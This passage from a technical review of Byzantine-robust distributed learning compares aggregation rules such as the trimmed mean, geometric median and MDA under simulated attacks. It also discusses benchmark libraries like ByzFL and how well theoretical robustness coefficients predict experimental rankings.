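Without a server, and with mildly uneven data, the methods based on means failed to converge with one Byzantine machine, while MDA's variant reached 77.8% accuracy and the box method for geometric medians reached 78.8%. With two Byzantine machines, MDA's variant reached 65% and the box method reached 62%. In theory, MDA's variant may never bring the machines' vectors closer together, but the models still learned under this attack. When each machine held examples of at most two digits, all the methods based on means or medians failed.

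These training runs tested only sign flipping, so they do not show how the geometric median would compare with MDA under a small shift. The paper's theory concerns how well each method approximates the geometric median of the honest inputs, whereas κ and λ concern their mean.

### Software libraries

Researchers often write their own code for these experiments, with different attacks and settings, which makes results hard to compare. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) presents a common library with all five rules, bucketing, mixing, and tuned versions of the small shift and the scaled reversal. Users can describe a whole set of experiments in one configuration file. According to the *ByzFL* paper, the earlier benchmark suite *Blades* (2022) reproduces the experiments of its own paper but is not built for extension, and general platforms such as Flower do not include simulated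 Byzantine attacks.

ByzFL scores a rule as the 2023 study does. It takes the highest test accuracy reached during the run for each attack, then reports the lowest of these values across attacks. Taking the minimum is sensible because rules often do well against some attacks and badly against others. But using the highest accuracy is optimistic, since a real server would need trustworthy test data to know when to stop.

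In one example with ten honest workers, two Byzantine workers and very uneven data, González and colleagues combine the trimmed mean with clipping and mixing. This combination does well under the tuned small shift but worse under the other two attacks. In the 2023 study, by contrast, the tuned small shift was the most harmful attack on the trimmed mean with mixing, so the worst attack depends on the setting as well as the rule.

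In a smaller example from the library, a simple attack can come close to the worst case. The three honest vectors (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9) have mean (4, 5, 6), and the one Byzantine vector is the negative of that mean. The trimmed mean returns (2.5, 3.5, 4.5), so its squared error is 0.375 times the honest variance. The exact worst-case coefficient for n = 4 and f = 1 is 0.5.

### Model size and number of workers

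The models in these experiments are small. Based on the published layer sizes, the MNIST network in the 2023 study has about 176,000 parameters, and the CIFAR-10 network in the 2022 study has about 1.3 million. Most of the experiments used 10 to 25 workers. The largest run described by Karimireddy and colleagues used 53 workers, and centred clipping with groups of two still worked well in that run as the Byzantine share approached 25%.

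*Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) runs similar tests on a deeper network, training ResNet-20, which has roughly 270,000 parameters, on CIFAR-10. It compares the two medians and the trimmed mean under three attacks, and gives the trimmed mean the true number of Byzantine workers. The paper also replaces the network's batch normalisation layers, which work poorly when workers hold different data, so the choice of network can affect the results.

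*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* (2026) tests the trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median in a much simpler model, with 10% or 20% of the machines Byzantine. Some attackers sent −5 times their true gradient. The error stayed bounded with both rules, but was larger and fluctuated more than without an attack. Such large vectors are an easier test than a small shift, because extreme values are easier to filter out.

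*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) examines training by only a few hospitals, too few for some rules to be used. Bulyan, for example, selects vectors with Krum and then trims them coordinate by coordinate. It requires n ≥ 4f + 3, so at least seven hospitals must take part to tolerate one Byzantine participant.

None of these experiments trained a large language model, and the two internet-trained language models mentioned at the start used none of the five rules. It is still unknown whether the rankings on MNIST carry over to models with billions of parameters.

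### How well the coefficients predict the rankings

The coefficients predict some broad patterns in the results. CGE has no finite coefficient, and it performed poorly even with momentum. The medians' κ does not approach zero when few workers are Byzantine, and the medians lost accuracy on uneven data even without an attack.

The coefficients are much less useful for ranking the resilient rules. For n = 17 and f = 4, the trimmed mean has κ* = 0.44, the smallest possible value. The coordinate-wise median has κ* = 1.6, and the geometric median has at least 1.6. But in the 2023 study, the geometric median's worst accuracy was 58%, compared with 27% for the trimmed mean and 19% for the coordinate-wise median. Its lead over the trimmed mean is too large for variation between seeds to explain.

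λ does no better in the test with ten machines, two of them Byzantine. It is 0.5 for MDA and about 2.2 for Krum*, a close relative of the Krum rule in that test, but MDA was the rule that failed to converge. Mixing is another mismatch. With 4 Byzantine workers among 17, it cannot improve the worst-case κ of the trimmed mean or the coordinate-wise median, but in the experiments it raised their lowest accuracies by 52 and 56 points.

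The simulated attacks did not produce the worst inputs for each rule, which partly explains the results. A rule with a large coefficient can do well if its worst case never occurs, and a stronger attack might change the ranking of the rules.

But stronger attacks would not remove every mismatch, because the coefficients compare the error with the honest spread, whereas progress in training depends on the error relative to the honest mean. In the sign-flipping calculation above, the trimmed mean's error is 8μ/9, so the step is only a ninth of its proper length. If the honest standard deviation is 10μ, the squared error is still only 0.8% of the honest variance, far below the 44% that κ* allows. On such uneven data, even the best possible κ does not guarantee progress.

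Small differences between rules may also be noise. With mixing, the four rules in the 2023 study had worst accuracies between 70% and 79%, and some varied by about nine points between seeds. Five seeds are too few to rank the trimmed mean above the two medians in these results. A more direct test of the coefficients would measure the error ratio at each step for all five rules, as Allouah and colleagues did for mixing and bucketing, and compare its largest value with κ*.
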